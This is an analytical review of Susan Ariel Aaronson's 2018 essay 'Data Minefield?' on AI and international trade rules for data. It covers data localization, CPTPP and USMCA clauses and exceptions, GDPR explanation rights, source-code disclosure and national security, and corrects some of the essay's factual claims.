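# Susan Ariel Aaronson's "Data Minefield?": artificial intelligence and trade in data

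## The essay and the trade rules it starts from

*Data Minefield? How AI Is Prodding Governments to Rethink Trade in Data* is a six-page essay by Susan Ariel Aaronson on how artificial intelligence (AI) relates to international trade law. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, published it online on April 3, 2018, in a series of essays on data policy, much of it about Canada. CIGI also published the series as a special report, *Data Governance in the Digital Age* (2018). The Institute for International Economic Policy at George Washington University reissued the essay as working paper 2018-11. Aaronson (2018) published the longer "Data Is Different" that November in a separate series, as CIGI Papers No. 197.

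Aaronson is a research professor of international affairs at George Washington University and a senior fellow at CIGI. She founded and directs the university's Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub, which maps how governments regulate data. When the essay appeared, she was working on a digital trade strategy for Canada. In later articles, such as *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, she extends her study of government policy from data to chips and computing power.

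Developers train AI systems on data from many countries. Much of that data moves as part of a commercial transaction, so Aaronson counts the movement as trade, which trade agreements already govern. She concludes that no nation can regulate AI alone, the first of four key points listed at the start of the essay. The second is that governments have barely begun to work out how to use and protect the kinds of data that go into AI. The third is that a country could change its comparative advantage (roughly, which industries it does relatively well in) by how it regulates data, for instance by making companies pay for personal data. The fourth is that Canada should monitor its domestic rules on AI data and its trade policy together, and fit one to the other.

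### The terms

A cross-border data flow is a movement of digital data from one country to another, where someone stores, processes or uses them. In a later book chapter, *Data Is Different So Policymakers Should Pay Close Attention to Its Governance*, Aaronson adds that an individual, company or government has to authorize the transfer. When a runner in Toronto logs a run on an app whose servers are in Oregon, data cross a border, though the runner may have bought nothing and no customs officer has inspected the transfer.

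Data localization is a legal requirement to store or process data on servers inside the country. *Data and Digital Trade Law* (Maciel, 2026), a report for the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), describes how these requirements vary in strictness. The mildest laws require only a local copy, often of tax or accounting records, and let the firm send the data abroad. Stricter laws require local storage and processing but permit transfers that meet preset conditions. The strictest forbid transfers without case-by-case government approval. They usually apply to data about health, biometrics or national security.

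A limit on transfers differs from a localization law, but it can also lead firms to store data locally. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its law on personal data, does not require firms to keep data in Europe, but it puts strict conditions on sending them out. Maciel points to Ireland, where many global technology firms have built up data centres partly to comply. Ireland's low corporate taxes also encouraged them to build there.

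Aaronson sorts the data that go into AI into four kinds. Personal data are about identifiable people, such as their birthdates. Public data are held by government or lie in the public domain, such as a census. Proprietary data are kept by a firm for its own use, such as its payroll. The fourth kind is metadata, which Aaronson uses to mean "allegedly anonymized personal data". The website of the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub has nearly the same definition. Readers who come to the essay from computing will probably misread the term, because it normally means data that describe other data, such as the time and length of a phone call rather than what the callers said. If someone can work out who the people in an anonymized data set are, the data were personal all along. The other kinds overlap as well, since a retailer's customer list is both personal and proprietary.

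A trade agreement is a treaty that binds governments rather than companies. Each government makes promises about its own laws, such as not favouring domestic firms over foreign ones, and if it breaks a promise, another party can start a dispute. Not every clause can be enforced this way. Polanco, in *Regulatory Convergence of Data Rules in Latin America*, calls a commitment "hard" when it obliges a government to follow a rule and another party can enforce it, and "soft" when it only calls for best efforts or cooperation. In a soft clause from 2006, Nicaragua and Taiwan affirmed the importance of working to maintain flows of information across borders. A Pacific trade pact has a hard clause: "Each Party shall allow the cross-border transfer of information by electronic means".

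An exception is a clause that lets a government break such a rule for a stated purpose, such as privacy or security, if it meets the treaty's conditions. Without one, a government that had promised free data flows could not lawfully stop hospital records from leaving the country.

### The rules in early 2018

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has the widest set of trade rules. Aaronson is right that its services treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), contains no general rule on data flows and applies to them only by implication. Her claim that the WTO "says nothing about data" is slightly overstated, because the treaty's privacy exception mentions personal data.

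On Maciel's account, the GATS can apply to data rules because it covers any government measure that affects trade in services, directly or indirectly. A ban on sending data abroad, for example, may come under the treaty because it affects foreign firms that sell cloud storage or bookkeeping over the internet. In every service sector, a government must publish its rules and must not favour one WTO member's suppliers over another's. It must open its market and treat foreign suppliers no worse than domestic ones only in the sectors it has agreed to open. Two countries could therefore have identical data laws and only one of them be in breach of the GATS.

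The WTO agreements date from 1994, when, as Polanco notes, people were already browsing the web with a program called Mosaic, so Aaronson is not quite right that negotiators drafted these rules before the invention of the internet. But the commercial internet came later, as did Google and Facebook, and her complaint that the rules are out of date still holds.

WTO members had tried to catch up. In 1998 they set up a work programme on electronic commerce and agreed to charge no customs duties on electronic transmissions for the time being. Progress was slow. In December 2017 a group of members, 44 by Polanco's count, declared that they would begin exploratory work towards negotiations on electronic commerce. Those negotiations had not yet begun when Aaronson wrote.

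Governments that wanted explicit rules on data wrote them into regional agreements instead. Aaronson is most interested in the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which 11 Pacific countries salvaged after the United States withdrew from the original Trans-Pacific Partnership. She picks out four of its provisions. Data may flow freely by default. Every member must have rules that protect privacy, which she calls a floor. No member may require data localization or make a firm disclose its source code. According to Polanco, the chapter on electronic commerce repeats the original pact word for word, so the 11 countries adopted rules that the United States had helped to negotiate.

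The United States still wanted such rules. Aaronson reports that while renegotiating the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) with Canada and Mexico, it proposed to protect algorithms (the procedures that programs carry out) as well as source code from compulsory disclosure. China's trade agreements, by her account, had no binding rules on data flows. The European Union was concentrating on domestic law, and the GDPR was due to apply from May 25, 2018, about seven weeks after the essay came out. The essay discusses the GDPR because it also applies to companies outside Europe that handle Europeans' data.

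### Two corrections

Aaronson states that, as of December 2017, the CPTPP was the only international trade agreement with explicit and binding language on the data flows that AI uses. This is wrong. Maciel traces the first binding clause to the free trade agreement between Mexico and Panama. The two governments signed it on April 3, 2014, and it entered into force on July 1, 2015, according to *Tratado de Libre Comercio México–Panamá*, a factsheet from the Latin American Integration Association (ALADI).

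Under the clause, each country "shall allow" its own persons and those of the other country to send electronic information into and out of its territory, in accordance with the law on personal data. "Shall allow" creates an obligation, and Polanco too counts this as the first binding rule. Polanco lists others that followed before the end of 2017: the 2015 version of the protocol of the Pacific Alliance (Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru), a 2016 agreement between Chile and Uruguay, and a 2017 agreement between Argentina and Chile.

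The sentence would still be wrong on two narrower readings. If Aaronson meant the first agreement with a developed set of data rules, Mexico–Panama would hardly qualify, because its data clause is a single sentence that defers to data protection law, and the chapter around it has no ban on localization. But the Pacific Alliance text of 2015 would qualify, since it has both a detailed clause on data flows and a ban on localization, with wording close to the CPTPP's. If she meant only rules about AI, the CPTPP itself would not qualify, because it does not mention AI.

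Aaronson could have said that the CPTPP was the most important of these agreements. It had 11 members, and the wording it took from the original Trans-Pacific Partnership became a template. Polanco finds a similar hard rule on data flows, mostly in the same words, in later agreements by Chile, Argentina, Peru, Mexico and Brazil.

Aaronson also mistakenly describes the CPTPP as "still being negotiated". The 11 governments had signed it on March 8, 2018, nearly four weeks before the essay appeared. The remark may be left over from an earlier draft, though her list of works cited includes an article of March 14, so she was still adding to the text after the signing. She could accurately have said that the agreement was not yet in force, since it did not take effect until December 30, 2018. The Australian government page she cites for its contents is filed under that description.

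Because of these two slips, Aaronson describes nearly the reverse of the position at the end of 2017. The one agreement she names was not yet binding on anyone, while the clause between Mexico and Panama had been in force for more than two years.

Aaronson's argument that data policy has become trade policy does not depend on how many governments had put data into their treaties, and is perhaps a little stronger if more had done so than she supposed. The title's claim that AI is prodding governments to rethink trade in data is weakened, because online business had given them a reason to write rules on data flows before AI gave them another. Mexico and Panama put their clause in a chapter on electronic commerce, among articles on electronic signatures and paperless customs forms, and it is hard to believe that AI was prodding either of them in 2014.

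Such clauses have since become much more common. Maciel reports September 2025 figures from the University of Lucerne's database, Trade Agreement Provisions on Electronic Commerce and Data (TAPED). Of its 477 agreements, 142 had a chapter on digital trade or electronic commerce, 74 (fewer than one in six) had provisions on cross-border data flows, and 44 had rules on data localization. The 74 is not directly comparable with Aaronson's "only one", because it counts binding and soft clauses together. The localization figure is a better guide to binding rules, since Polanco found in an earlier count from the same database that the large majority of localization provisions were binding. That count had 17 agreements with such provisions, so the number has more than doubled if the coding has stayed the same.

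## Why Aaronson calls AI a trade issue

Aaronson makes her case that "AI is a trade policy issue" in a few paragraphs, without numbering the steps. In order, they are:

1. Machine learning, the method behind most current AI, needs very large and varied sets of data.
2. Developers get those data from many countries.
3. Many of these flows are "directly or indirectly associated with a commercial transaction", so they are "essentially traded".
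4. Trade rules therefore already govern AI.
5. So no nation can regulate AI alone.

The claim that the data are traded is the weakest of these, but the argument can do without it.

### How much data AI needs, and from where

Aaronson supports the claim that AI systems "must ingest huge volumes of data" by quoting Victoria Espinel, the head of BSA, an association of software companies. Espinel was testifying to the US House of Representatives in October 2017, at a hearing about the harm that "protectionist" data policies do to American jobs. She had every reason to stress how much BSA's members need foreign data, but her claim fairly described most machine learning at the time. A program that recognizes faces or translates sentences learns from examples and, up to a point, does better with more of them.

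This premise was not true of all AI even then. In the same month, Google's DeepMind reported that its program AlphaGo Zero had reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself, without any records of human games. Developers have since extended the idea to language models, which they train partly on text generated by other models and reward for solving mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Better training methods also get more out of the same data. But these techniques usually start from a model that has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and they work best where a computer can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Developers of medical systems still need real patients' records. The premise therefore holds for much of AI, but developers no longer always need more data from people to improve a model.

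The variety of data matters as well as the volume. *Data Is Different* (Aaronson, 2018) describes an agreement between the government of Zimbabwe and CloudWalk Technology, a Chinese start-up, for a large facial recognition programme. Zimbabwe was to send CloudWalk a database of its citizens' faces. The company had built its system on Chinese faces and wanted a wider range of facial types, which it could not get from China despite the country's much larger population. The government's reported aim was public safety, but Aaronson warns that the government could also use the system to watch its citizens more closely.

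The case is good evidence that some AI depends on data from abroad, but not all AI does. A hospital, for example, can train a model on its own scans. A large country can also make substantial progress in AI with domestic data. Dan Ciuriak (2018), in *Digital Trade*, points to Tencent and Alibaba, which each reached a market value of about US$500 billion while China's "Great Firewall" restricted the flow of data across the country's borders.

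It can also be hard to say which country data come from. Suppose a Toronto newspaper keeps its website on a server in Virginia, and a firm in California copies the articles. The text is Canadian, but the copying moves nothing out of Canada. By November 2018 Aaronson had written that researchers struggle to tell an import from an export because location is hard to determine on the internet and people can trade the same data repeatedly within nanoseconds.

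### Whether the data are traded

In the April essay, Aaronson herself described the flows as "essentially traded". In November she attributed the phrase to "many executives and policy makers" and gave a reason to doubt it, citing a US Department of Commerce finding that three of the four types of cross-border data flow are not affiliated with a transaction.

| Type of flow | Examples | Price |
|---|---|---|
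| Purely non-commercial traffic | Government and military communications | None |
| Transactions between buyers and sellers | Online banking, advertising, sales through a platform | Market price |
| Exchanges between or within businesses | Supply chain, personnel and design information | Zero |
| Data and services delivered to and from end users | Free email, search results, maps, social media | Zero |

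Only the transactions between buyers and sellers are trade in the ordinary sense. The Department counted types of data flow rather than volumes, so this does not mean that three quarters of the data are untraded. The finding does not flatly contradict the essay either. Advertising funds a free search engine, so a search is indirectly associated with a commercial transaction even though the person searching buys nothing. But indirect association is a weak test, because almost everything a company does is indirectly associated with a sale and nearly every data flow would pass.

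Ciuriak has a better argument for treating free services as trade. He regards them as barter, in which the user gets a service and the platform gets the user's data. When the two are in different countries, he counts the exchange as a new mode of trade, whose full value is visible only in the platform's stock-market value. Ciuriak (2023) later describes data as "captured rather than acquired in a market transaction". This is harder to reconcile with barter, because people who barter normally know they are making an exchange.

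Aaronson gives the example of a person who asks a translation app where to find the best *pommes frites* in Paris. The question and reply belong with free search and maps if the app is free, but are part of a sale if the user pays a subscription. Aaronson adds that the app will rely on many other search queries and databases. A translation model does not have to look these up when it gets the question, because it has already learned from examples in training. The training data came in a separate flow, from other people and perhaps years before. Whether the user pays for the app does not determine whether anyone paid for those data.

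Web pages fit the claim worst. Developers of language models collect much of their training text by scraping, which means using a program to copy public web pages. No price is agreed, and the site's owner may not know about the copying. The zero-price types in the table come closest to describing this, but they assume two parties who deal with each other. If the owner gets nothing back, scraping isn't barter either. When a publisher sells a developer a licence to its archive, as several have done since 2023, the same articles are covered by an ordinary sale.

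CloudWalk's agreement looks more like trade than scraping does because, on Aaronson's account, the company would get facial data and the government would get a surveillance system. However, the people in the database were not a party to this barter, and calling it trade does not settle whether the government was entitled to make it.

### What trade rules already cover

The weakness of "essentially traded" does limited damage to Aaronson's argument, because trade rules generally do not depend on whether anyone paid for the data. The GATS, for instance, can apply to a ban on transfers that hurts a foreign cloud company, even if the data are free. The CPTPP's data clause applies to a transfer "for the conduct of the business of a covered person", roughly an investor or service supplier from a member country. A firm that scrapes web pages to train a product it sells is very probably moving data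 for the conduct of its business. Aaronson could have dropped the claim about trade and argued from the scope of the rules.

The rules have also spread to the countries that most concern Aaronson. *Reinforce, Don't Reopen*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that the United States, Mexico and Canada have had an enforceable chapter on moving data, local storage and the disclosure of source code since 2020.

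Trade rules limit what governments may do to a company's data, and some agreements also limit officials' power to demand its source code. But no clause on data flows requires a medical model to be accurate or a hiring model to be fair, so it is too strong to say that trade rules "govern AI".

The conclusion that no nation can regulate AI alone needs more support than Aaronson gives it. She writes that "Canada alone cannot determine how AI is used", because developers depend on cross-border data to train many applications. This confuses how developers train a system with how people use it. A government can forbid its police to use facial recognition, or require a doctor to confirm a computer's diagnosis, without knowing where the training data came from. It has far less control over training in another country. For example, a new privacy law in Zimbabwe will do little for a Zimbabwean whose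 face is already on a server in China.

How far a government can act alone also depends on its size. Aaronson (2021) writes in *Data is disruptive* that small countries, even technically capable ones such as Canada, may lack influence over the largest technology firms. The United States and China have some influence over the firms based there, and the European Union has influence because its market is large. Her conclusion is therefore about right for Canada but too strong for the European Union.

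### Economies of scale and the three data realms

Aaronson also has an economic reason for bringing AI into trade policy. A firm has economies of scale when its cost per unit falls as it produces more. Aaronson uses the term more loosely, to mean that companies and researchers need a great deal of data. She usually mentions it with economies of scope, which come from combining different kinds of data, as when a shop learns more from purchases and locations together than from either separately.

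In Aaronson's figures, Canada has 38 million people, and its companies and researchers will need more data than those people can provide. Adding the 318 million people in the United States brings the total to 356 million, more than nine times Canada's population. For a disease that affects one person in a million, a Canadian hospital network could train a model on about 38 patients at home, or about 356 if it could also use American records. For a common disease, the extra patients would add much less, because Canadian records would already include plenty of cases.

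A treaty clause on free data flows stops governments from blocking a transfer, but it does not pool the data or oblige an American hospital or search company to share any with a Canadian competitor. The clause also applies in both directions, so American companies with many Canadian users may gain more from it than Canadian start-ups do.

Aaronson thought the three largest markets were pursuing scale in different ways. The United States seemed to be using trade agreements to reach data beyond its population, although it had left the Trans-Pacific Partnership the year before. China relied on its large population, weak and poorly enforced privacy rules, and subsidies meant to persuade foreign companies to do AI research there. In November she added that Chinese officials restrict data flows both within the country and across its borders, which helps maintain the Communist Party's power.

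Aaronson considered the European Union's approach the most balanced. Its members were building a single digital market, and they recognized that people would not keep supplying data unless they trusted the law to protect them. But some analysts expected the GDPR to make AI more expensive and less accurate, and she acknowledged that it could undermine the EU's ability to innovate.

She and Patrick Leblond, another CIGI fellow, developed this comparison into a thesis about "data realms". In *Another Digital Divide*, Aaronson and Leblond (2018) argue that the United States, the European Union and China have each created a realm with its own approach to governing data, and that other countries have become "rule takers". The split could undermine the WTO's ability to govern trade in data, but it also gives the three a reason to look for common ground there. Countries such as Canada, Mexico and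 Australia, which trade with all three, have to pay to comply with each set of rules they follow.

The boundaries between the realms have changed. By 2021 Aaronson thought the United States had clearly shifted towards treating control of data as essential to national security, which brought it closer to China's position. India, outside all three realms, was also claiming its citizens' data as a sovereign asset.

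In the same report, Aaronson wrote that researchers could not yet establish whether economies of scale and scope in data would give a competitive advantage. She was criticizing governments that try to keep their citizens' data at home, but the doubt applies equally to her earlier claim that Canada needs a larger pool of data. If scale brings no advantage, Canada gains little from access to American data, just as China gains little by keeping its own data in. Her case for free flows would then have to depend on her other argument, that data are more useful to society when people share and combine them.

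Ciuriak has become more confident about scale. In 2018 he called the advantage of firms with privileged access to data "a hypothesis", but Ciuriak (2026) lists steep economies of scale among the established features of the data-driven economy. He attributes them to the investment needed to capture, classify, curate and make money from data, and gives Google's server farms as an example. These advantages belong to companies that have already made the investment, and a country does not acquire them simply by having a large population or by signing a treaty with a country that has one.

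### Should trade agreements govern AI data?

"AI is a trade policy issue" could mean that trade rules affect AI, or that governments should use trade agreements to govern the data behind it. The first claim does not establish the second, on which Aaronson had leaned both ways. She and Leblond published *NAFTA is the Wrong Venue to Govern Digital Trade* in 2017. But in *Information Please*, which CIGI first published that same year, Aaronson (2018) urged Canada, Mexico and the United States to make NAFTA "the first digital economy trade agreement".

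Two months before Aaronson's essay, Ciuriak, a former deputy chief economist at Canada's trade ministry, published the opposing case, also with CIGI. Ciuriak argues that data are not "treaty-ready". Industrial countries signed treaties on patents and copyright after they had seen which rules worked, but governments were making binding promises on data at the start of a new kind of economy, before anyone knew what regulation it would need. The treaties covering data contain exceptions for legitimate public policies, but experts disagree about how much these allow. A government that is unsure may drop a sensible rule for fear of a dispute, an effect known as regulatory chill.

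He also objects on economic grounds. If data are the most valuable capital of the new economy, a country that promises to let its data leave the country gives up its claim to that capital without compensation. He recalls that Canada accepted stronger and stronger rules on intellectual property in trade negotiations, while technology companies fell from about 40 percent of the Toronto Stock Exchange to about 1.5 percent. This is weak evidence, because he does not show that the treaties caused the decline, and the 40 percent dates from the height of the technology bubble.

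In *Trade Law in a Data-Driven Economy*, the law professor Gregory Shaffer (2021) accepts trade rules on data but wants them to be modest. Tariffs usually protect domestic industries, so governments have good reason to limit their own power to impose them. But democracies may reasonably disagree about the purposes of privacy and security rules, and later change their minds, so Shaffer would leave most regulation at the national level. He also sees a benefit in countries having different rules. In the 2008 financial crisis, China's banks were less exposed to the American housing market than others were, and China could keep buying other countries' goods. A world with several systems for regulating data might likewise survive the failure of one.

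Shaffer proposes a WTO agreement that would cover matters such as electronic signatures, fraud and spam, and give poorer countries more time and technical help. On the harder questions, regulators would report to one another, review each other's results and adjust their rules as they learned. He admits this approach works badly where powerful interests prefer not to learn.

Aaronson does not answer either of them directly in these works, but her texts suggest a reply. She would probably tell Ciuriak that a country cannot keep data out of trade law by waiting, because the old WTO rules already apply to it by implication, and that if Canada stays out of the negotiations, others will write the new rules. But she shares part of his worry. In *Data Is Different*, she quotes him asking whether governments understand the value of what they concede, and gives Zimbabwe's agreement with CloudWalk as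 an example. She also wants each country to settle a national plan for its data before seeking rules that are compatible but not identical.

That brings her close to Shaffer as well. She would differ from him mainly over the exceptions. He wants them broad enough to accommodate different values, while she wants governments to define them more precisely, because otherwise, as she put it in 2021, "the exceptions risk becoming the rule". To address the remaining conflict between free data flows and public trust, Aaronson and Leblond (2020) propose in *A Plurilateral "Single Data Area" Is the Solution to Canada's Data Trilemma* that countries with similar standards form a common area. Data could then leave Canada without losing the protection Canadians expect.

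The reply answers Ciuriak's economic objection better than his legal one. China is his best example of a country that gained by keeping its data, but its companies had a home market of 1.4 billion people, and it is hard to see how Canada could do the same with 38 million. His legal objection, regulatory chill, does not depend on a country's size. More precise exceptions would reduce the chill only if they allowed the rules that governments turn out to need, and Ciuriak argues that nobody yet knows what those rules are.

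## Free data flows against privacy, security and open algorithms

A trade agreement's exceptions mostly determine how much room it leaves for regulation. In the agreements Aaronson describes, data flows freely by default, and a government that wants to stop a transfer has to justify the restriction. Aaronson lists public morals, public order, public health, public safety and privacy as acceptable reasons, and adds that the restriction must be necessary and distort trade as little as possible. These conditions are roughly those of the general exception that the CPTPP borrows from the GATS. The CPTPP's data clause also has its own exception, which doesn't list acceptable reasons and probably has a looser test.

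### How the exception works

NUS Centre for International Law's *Selected provisions* (2023) presents the clause, Article 14.11, alongside its counterparts in two other agreements. A government may restrict transfers "to achieve a legitimate public policy objective", but not in a way that amounts to "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade". The restrictions also must not be "greater than are required to achieve the objective". Article 14.13, which bans data localization, has the same exception.

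Suppose a CPTPP country requires anyone who trains AI on patients' records to keep those records on servers inside the country. The records come from private clinics, since the chapter does not apply to information that a government holds. A foreign company wants to train its model in its own country, and its government challenges the law under the agreement. The law breaks both articles, so the outcome depends on whether the exception covers it.

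Showing that the aim is legitimate is the easy part. *Indigenous Data Sovereignty & Digital Trade Law* (2024), a law review article that works through similar cases, notes that the CPTPP gives no examples of legitimate aims. WTO tribunals have taken "legitimate" to mean lawful, justifiable or proper, and they look at what else the treaty protects. Protecting patients' privacy would qualify, because the CPTPP itself requires its members to protect personal information. Giving local AI start-ups a head start probably would not. The law review article also argues that the aim need not be one that the negotiators foresaw, which helps a government with a new concern about AI.

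On discrimination, the law will favour companies that already have servers in the country, but that follows from keeping the records there. A law that shut out foreign-owned companies even when they used local servers would be different, because the exclusion would not protect patients any further.

The hardest condition to meet is that the law must restrict data transfers no more than necessary. The complaining government can propose a milder alternative, such as encryption, a binding contract with the foreign company, or transfers only to countries with similar privacy laws. But the alternative must protect patients as well as the law does, at the level the country has chosen. Australia won a WTO dispute over plain cigarette packets because its opponents could not show that a milder measure would contribute as much to public health. If the country has decided that no foreign court should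 be able to obtain the records, a contract is not an adequate alternative, because it does not free the company from having to obey a court order.

The same reasoning could also count against the law. As Maciel points out, the US CLOUD Act gives American authorities access to data that firms hold abroad. If the country lets an American cloud company run the local servers, foreign courts can still reach the data. The law would have a good chance if it covered only identifiable records and treated every company alike, but a poor one if it also covered data from which nobody could identify a patient.

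The wording varies between agreements, and the differences could decide a dispute. *Indigenous Data Sovereignty & Digital Trade Law* reads the CPTPP's "required" as giving regulators more leeway than the GATS's "necessary". In a WTO agreement on food safety, a measure is more restrictive than "required" only if a *significantly* less restrictive alternative exists. This reading is plausible, though it depends heavily on one word.

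The USMCA, which replaced NAFTA, uses the word "necessary". A footnote also rules out measures that treat a transfer differently solely because it crosses a border, if this puts foreign firms at a competitive disadvantage. The health law does almost exactly that. In the text published by Global Affairs Canada, *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, the ban on localization has no exception of its own, so the government would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions. Under the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which includes China, each government by contrast decides for itself what is necessary, and the others may not dispute its security measures.

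Canada belongs to both the CPTPP and the USMCA, so its laws must satisfy the stricter of the two where American companies are concerned. *Uploading CPTPP and USMCA Provisions to the WTO's Digital Trade Negotiations* concludes that these commitments could defeat data protection policies that Canada may later want.

### The record at the WTO

Governments that relied on the WTO's general exceptions have usually lost. Rangel (2022), in *WTO General Exceptions*, counted 48 attempts in 26 years and two successes, both measures to conserve natural resources. In eight cases the exception never received full consideration. Of the other 40, nine failed because the measure did not serve a listed aim, 17 because its link to the aim was too weak, and 12 because the way the government applied it did not pass the discrimination test.

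Rangel wrote the report for Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns against such trade rules, and the count is harsh. It leaves out the dispute over a European ban on asbestos, in which the WTO's Appellate Body agreed that the ban met the exception but found that it broke no rule, so the exception wasn't needed. The loss rate is also only slightly higher than in WTO disputes overall. By Rangel's figures, among cases that reach a final ruling, the defending government loses 96 percent of those in which it invoked a general exception. It loses about 91 percent of all such cases, presumably because governments bring the cases they expect to win.

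None of those disputes was about a limit on data transfers, but the one over the American ban on online gambling is probably the closest. In 2005 the Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals. The United States still lost, because it had not shown that the ban applied equally to American companies that took bets on horse races. The CPTPP's data clause drops the closed list of aims and may loosen the necessity test, but it repeats the discrimination test almost word for word. A government with a health-data law should therefore worry less about its reasons than about any exemptions it grants to local firms.

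Aaronson asked for "greater clarity" about when governments may use the exceptions to protect people from the misuse of algorithms, and the WTO record supports her request. She later turned it into a proposal.

### Privacy and the right to an explanation

The European Union put its protection against algorithms into domestic law. According to Aaronson, Article 21 of the GDPR lets people opt out of advertisements tailored by algorithms. Article 22 lets them contest a legal or similarly significant decision made by an algorithm and ask for a human to intervene. A company that breaks the regulation faces a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4 percent of its global revenue, whichever is higher.

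Her summary of Article 22 is a little too broad, because the article covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing. A bank can avoid it by having an employee make a real decision with the computer's advice. Article 21 is wider than she suggests, since people can also object to some uses of their data other than advertising.

When Aaronson wrote, experts disagreed about whether a company also had to explain how its algorithm reached a decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi had argued in 2017 that it did not. Article 22 does not mention explanations, which appear only in a recital, part of the non-binding preamble. Other articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the three took this to mean a general description of the system, given in advance. Aaronson paraphrases them as saying that companies must disclose that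 they use algorithms but need not explain the use clearly to an average citizen.

Nick Wallace and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sympathetic to the technology industry, expected the GDPR to be much more burdensome. In their 2018 report, they argued that duties to explain and review decisions would make AI more expensive and push developers towards simpler, less accurate models. They also thought most firms did not understand their responsibilities. Aaronson reports both positions without choosing between them.

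The EU's Court of Justice has since settled much of the legal question. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. This closed an easy way around Article 22. Another case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the system had actually used her data. She based her claim on Article 15, the right of access, which Aaronson does not mention.

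So the ruling went against Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi on the main point. But the Court did not order the company to publish its algorithm, and said that a complex formula would not count as an explanation. It might be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result, which is close to a method that Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed with Chris Russell. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator has to weigh the company's interests against the customer's. A developer can meet the duty to explain without giving up a complicated model, so the ruling also weakens part of Wallace and Castro's case.

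Lawmakers went further in the AI Act of 2024. Its Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organization uses a high-risk AI system to help make a decision that significantly affects them, even if a human makes the final choice. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems and to make it easier for developers to train AI on personal data. The Commission had evidently come to share some of Wallace and Castro's worries about cost.

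Aaronson called the EU's approach the most balanced, but ended her discussion by saying that a "regulation designed to build AI" could undermine European AI. The GDPR is a privacy law and was not designed to build AI. Her two judgments are compatible if the trust it creates brings in more data than its costs drive away, but she offered no evidence that it does. Maciel cites a 2025 estimate by the OECD and the WTO that global exports would rise by 3.6 percent if every country combined open data flows with safeguards. This supports balancing the two in general, but doesn't show whether the GDPR strikes the right balance.

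### Source code and algorithms

In the NAFTA talks, the United States proposed a ban on forced disclosure. Aaronson objected that the ban would protect American companies even where Canada or Mexico wanted disclosure for good reasons, such as stopping discrimination or disinformation. She saw the proposal as an attempt to use trade rules to "protect" the American advantage in AI.

Software companies had their own reasons to oppose forced disclosure of source code. Source code is often a firm's most valuable trade secret, and if an official leaks it to a competitor, a court cannot make it secret again. Attackers can also search it for flaws. In March 2018 the US government accused China of pressing foreign companies to hand over technology in return for market access, and a ban on forced disclosure was one response.

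The final text, Article 19.16 of the USMCA, gave the industry most of what it wanted. Member governments may not demand access to source code, or "an algorithm expressed in that source code", before letting a company from another member country sell its software. But a regulator or court may require a company to make either available "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against leaks. Aaronson's objection therefore applies more to the proposal than to the final text.

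Critics still find the exception too narrow. Public Citizen's *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025) argues that a regulator may need to see the code before it can justify an investigation, and that the exception will help only after someone has documented harm. The second complaint seems overstated, because an "inspection" or "examination" does not have to wait for proof of harm. But the word "specific" makes it doubtful that a government could require every developer of hiring software to submit its code before sale. Public Citizen is also right that the clause restricts outside audits, since it gives access to regulators but not to researchers or the public.

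The CPTPP's source code clause covers only mass-market software and does not mention algorithms, but it lacks a comparable exception for investigations. An article from the Japan Economic Foundation notes that governments may need source code to assess AI safety, and points to the treaty's general and security exceptions. A safety regulator that relied on the general exceptions would have to pass the tests that most governments have failed at the WTO.

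Both sides of this argument may have overrated source code. A modern AI model's behaviour depends largely on its weights, the numbers it acquires in training, so someone reading only the code could not tell whether the model treats women's job applications fairly. An auditor can learn more by running the model on many applications and comparing the results, and Article 19.16 does not forbid governments from requiring such a test. It is less clear whether the article protects the weights. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* lists a side letter on source code and model weights as a possible outcome of the agreement's 2026 review. Industry groups want stronger rules on source code and data flows, according to Public Citizen's *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Review*.

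### National security

Aaronson barely discusses national security beyond including it in her list of exceptions. The essay opens with Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world, but she does not ask whether a rival's access to data might be dangerous.

Aaronson took up that question two years later in *Data Is Dangerous* (2020), which compared how the United States, Canada and Germany regard "data troves", large stores of personal data held by companies. Her five cases were Facebook, the running app Strava, FaceApp, ToTok and TikTok. Canadian and German officials worried mainly about where companies stored and processed data, and whether their countries' laws would still apply on an American company's cloud. American officials worried about who owned the data, so they banned certain apps and reviewed foreign purchases of companies with large troves.

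Aaronson thought the American government was addressing the wrong problem, because the United States had no strong national privacy law. For example, a Chinese company bought the dating app Grindr in 2016, and engineers in Asia had access to its database for several months. The US government later forced a sale. But an app can still sell data under a new owner, and a foreign government barred from getting the data by buying the company can get it from a broker.

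American trade policy changed in October 2023, when the US Trade Representative withdrew support for proposals at the WTO on data flows, localization and source code. The United States had favoured the free flow of data since at least 1997, when President Clinton announced a framework for electronic commerce, as Tech Policy Press' *Americans Benefit from WTO Rules Governing the Free Flow of Data* recounts. The official reason for the withdrawal was that Congress needed room to decide how to regulate large technology companies. This is Ciuriak's worry about regulatory chill, now raised by the country that had pressed hardest for the rules. An article in Lawfare criticized the decision as out of step with the rest of the government, which treated trusted data flows among democracies as a security interest in themselves.

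The electronic commerce text that WTO negotiators published in July 2024 has no rules on any of the three subjects. The United States did not join even this version, and said the text's security exception needed more work.

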